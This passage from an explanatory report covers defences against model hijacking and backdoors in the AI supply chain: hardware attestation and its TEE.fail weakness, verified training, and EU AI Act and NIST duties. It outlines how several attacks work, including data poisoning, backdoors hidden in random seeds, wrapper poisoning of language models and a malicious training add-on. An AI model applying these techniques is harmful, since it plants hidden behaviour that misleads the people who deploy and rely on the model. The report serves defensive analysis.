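Secure hardware requires much less computation. Some processors can run a program in an area of memory that the computer's operator can't read or change, and then sign a statement of which program ran on which data. Erfan and colleagues list several systems that apply this to AI. One of them, AICert, links the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model in a single record.

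Confidential computing may slow a model by only a few percent. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries, and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters. They didn't test training, which could slow down more when many chips exchange data.

The weakness is that a dishonest trainer may own the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on secure servers with Intel and AMD processors. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys that let them forge the signed statements. A client would be safer if a cloud company with no stake in the model ran the hardware.

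### Which hijacks verified training would exclude

Suppose a company gives a trainer 60,000 labelled digits, the training code, the starting weights and the order of the examples, and receives a valid proof that these produced the delivered model. The trainer can't have used CAMH, because also training on traffic signs would have produced different weights. The trainer could still fit a private layer to the clean model's scores, but would gain no more than an untouched model already allows.

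The company has to choose the random numbers itself, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in them.

The same proof would accept a model hijacked with Chameleon, because the camouflaged samples are already in the dataset when the company hands it over. An honest trainer who follows every instruction therefore produces a hijacked model, and the proof shows only that the model was trained on the poisoned data.

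The uploader of a model on a hub chooses its training data, so a proof helps only if the uploader also publishes the data and someone inspects it. The table shows which attackers each measure would stop from adding a second task, assuming a third-party trainer has to use the client's data, code and random choices.

| Measure | Data supplier | Third-party trainer | Hub uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
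| Signature on the model | No | No | Only if they alter or imitate someone else's model |
| Signature on the dataset | Only if they alter someone else's dataset | No | No |
| Provenance record or bill of materials | No, but it helps trace affected models | Only if an independent service writes it | Only if an independent service writes it and someone inspects the data |
| Safe file format or malware scan | No | No | No |
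| Training log that the client reruns | No | Yes, unless they can forge the log | Only if someone inspects the data |
| Cryptographic proof of training | No | Yes, but only practical for tiny models | Only if someone inspects the data |
| Secure hardware | No | Yes, unless they can break into the hardware | Only if someone inspects the data |

No measure stops a data supplier who poisons their own dataset. The owner would have to inspect the data to find the poison, and mislabelled images like those Chameleon produces would be a good first thing to look for.

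### Changing the software around the model

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the software that uses them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered both the wrapper (the code that prepares prompts and processes answers) and its settings file. The output changed only when the two altered files were used together, so inspecting either one alone could miss the attack. The attack worked in every type of deployment they tested, which covered fifteen language and vision-language models.

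A signature on the weights alone would not reveal this change. Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, would stop an outsider from altering it. But a dishonest publisher could sign a bundle that already contained the altered files.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacked image generators through their random numbers. These generators start from random noise, so an attacker who controls the noise can control much of the picture. When the user typed a prompt the attacker had expected, the generator reproduced the attacker's chosen picture exactly, even though the model file was identical to the official release. Supplying the noise from a separate hardware device stopped the attack.

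Software can also corrupt a model while an honest trainer is training it. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious add-on for the software that runs the training calculations. The add-on strengthened the effect of poisoned examples so much that a single one could plant a backdoor with a success rate above 97%. Signing the add-on would only confirm that the trainer had installed the published version. A proof of the training script alone would not cover the libraries it uses, so the client would have to rerun part of the training with separately obtained software to catch the attack.

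These attacks need access to the owner's or trainer's software, whereas a CAMH attacker only needs to query the model after the owner deploys it.

### Who is responsible

The EU AI Act puts most of the responsibility on the provider. A company that has an AI system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, so outsourcing the training does not pass the role to the trainer. A company also becomes the provider of someone else's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

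For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to identify people from their faces, the Act requires measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pre-trained components, where appropriate. The provider must also have a written agreement with outside suppliers, which would include a third-party trainer. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

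A company that only uses a high-risk system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help it find an attacker's queries.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so an owner has to check which date applies. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open-source models. These rules don't cover an ordinary digit reader.

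Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer a person's sexual orientation from biometric data such as their face, a use that matches an example in the first hijacking paper. The ban doesn't mention hijacked models, so it is unclear how a regulator would treat an owner whose classifier did this without their knowledge.

The Act has no separate duties for model hubs. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a site that hosts other people's files is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. A hub that scans for malware and removes what it finds would therefore have little legal reason to look for second tasks.

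NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises organisations to check the integrity and origin of models and data before using them. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends planning for risks from third-party software and data, and continuing to monitor pre-trained models after deployment. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, similarly suggest checksums or signatures, audits of outside contributions, and testing in an isolated environment.

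A contract can be more specific than any of these. To guard against CAMH, the client could require the trainer to:

- use only the listed data, code and random choices, all identified by their hashes;
- save the weights at agreed intervals and let the client or an auditor rerun any of them;
- sign the delivered model and the training log;
- pay for the damage if the model turns out to have a second task that the trainer added.

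The client needs data suppliers to make a different guarantee, covering the origin and labels of their examples, and to accept an inspection. These records would also help settle who was to blame for a hijack. If rerunning the logged training on the agreed data gives a matching result, the owner can no longer blame the trainer, because the second task came from the data, from software that both runs shared, or from what a clean model can already do.
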